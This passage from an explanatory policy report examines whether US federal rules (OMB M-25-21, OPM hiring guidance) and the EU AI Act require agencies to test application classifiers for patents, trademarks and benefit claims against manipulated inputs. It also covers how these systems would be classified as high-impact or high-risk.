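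The Dutch auditors' approach makes agencies easier to compare, while the American auditors could explain in more detail why one office's tools had gone wrong. Neither group appears to have tested a classifier with adversarial inputs. The American auditors worked from documents, interviews and a survey, and the Dutch framework's security checks include checking who has access to a system.

Public auditors may not run such tests because they usually check whether an agency follows its own rules, and they may have no machine-learning specialists. But a useful first test does not require much expertise. The patent office told the inspector general that it had explored comparing automatic classification with its contractors' work. Adding a few hundred reworded or altered applications to that comparison would show whether the software or the contractors are easier to mislead.

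### US rules for high-impact AI

The main US rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB requires federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on companies as well as individuals, including effects on their access to critical government services.

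Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, and monitor it once it is in use. Someone who took no part in developing the system must review the impact assessment. An agency without access to the model must test it another way, for example by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. The agency must also train its staff, provide human oversight, and give people affected by a decision a chance to appeal where appropriate.

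OMB lists "purposefully inducing AI to misclassify an input" among the ways AI can create risks, but none of its minimum safeguards explicitly requires an agency to attack its own system. Testing must reflect expected real-world outcomes, and monitoring must look for harm to performance and security. An official who expects applicants to cheat could reasonably conclude that these duties include adversarial tests, while another could test only ordinary applications and still claim to comply. OMB could remove the doubt by explicitly requiring agencies to test manipulated inputs.

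#### Which application classifiers are high-impact?

OMB presumes AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical federal services and benefits, or for detecting attempts to use government services fraudulently. A model that scores benefit claims would often qualify. A tool that flags fake trademark specimens might too, if officials refused applications mainly because of its output.

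Patent and trademark classification probably falls outside the definition. OMB says that human oversight alone does not exempt a system, but that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. A patent examiner refuses an application because of an earlier invention, not because of the application's CPC symbol.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, took a similar view of AI in recruitment. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the agency advised that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and the reasoning before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape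 the safeguards.

The objection is especially convincing for classifiers that decide what an official sees, because nobody can independently review a trademark that is missing from the search results. If the agency's own test shows that a wrong code often hides earlier marks, the agency should apply the safeguards even if it is unclear whether the formal definition covers the classifier.

It is unclear how the Commerce Department, the patent office's parent department, applies the rules. Epley (2025), in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, reported that the department had not yet written its own definition of high-impact AI. Its chief information officer must approve every AI system, and the department can shut down one that breaks its policy. It could use these powers to require adversarial testing, though the plan does not mention such testing.

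Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Commerce Department had neither replied to questions nor posted an updated inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy had reclassified some systems as not high-impact, so they no longer had to apply the safeguards to them. Some of these reclassifications may be correct, but they matter as much to an audit as the software's decisions on applications.

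### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and other attacks.

The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not require testing against a particular attack. It also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's output. A developer might argue that applicants are authorised because they have permission to file a picture. This argument seems weak because permission to file does not include permission to manipulate the result, and the specific mention of adversarial examples would lose much of its purpose if ordinary users could not count as unauthorised.

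Most high-risk systems used for public services do not need an outside audit before deployment. The developer checks compliance internally, so an agency that wants an independent attack on the system should require one in the contract.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Application classifiers would normally fall under the earlier date, if they are high-risk at all.

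#### Which application classifiers are high-risk?

Annex III lists uses, so a classifier's technical design alone does not determine whether the annex covers it. The table shows how the list applies to the main examples discussed so far.

| Use | Likely status under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Deciding eligibility for essential public benefits | High-risk |
| Helping to examine asylum, visa or residence applications | High-risk |
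| Assigning patent or trademark codes | Not listed |
| Checking that a passport photograph matches the applicant | Generally excluded as one-to-one verification |
| Checking a farm subsidy claim against satellite images | Probably not listed, since the benefit category concerns essential assistance |

Article 15 would therefore not require a patent or trademark office to protect its classifier from altered drawings. A tool that sends benefit claims to different levels of scrutiny is more likely to be covered, because it can affect whether someone receives money they need.

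A listed system can still be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) gives the example of recruitment software that only supports a human recruiter. The law firm adds that human involvement can nevertheless suggest that an exemption applies.

#### Does the exemption cover sorting documents?

As Cuatrecasas summarises the exemption, a listed system that poses no significant risk qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. But the Act never exempts a listed system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or economic situation.

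Software that separates medical certificates from payslips in benefit claims would normally be exempt, because it only identifies the type of document. Software that sorts the same claims into "pay" and "investigate" would not be, because the label influences what happens to the claimant and the software may be profiling them. A tool that sorts claims by the kind of benefit requested falls between these examples. It would probably be exempt if every unit applied the same scrutiny and staff could easily return a misdirected claim.

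Because the draft guidelines apply to the system as a whole, presenting the sorting step as a separate product would not help it qualify for the exemption. Anyone who relies on the exemption must also document why, as Gowling WLG notes. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version was scheduled for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

An audit for manipulation can help decide whether a sorting tool deserves the exemption. Auditors could give officials claims that differ only in their label and compare the decisions. If officials refuse claims labelled "investigate" much more often than identical claims labelled "pay", the agency would struggle to argue that the label does not materially influence the outcome.
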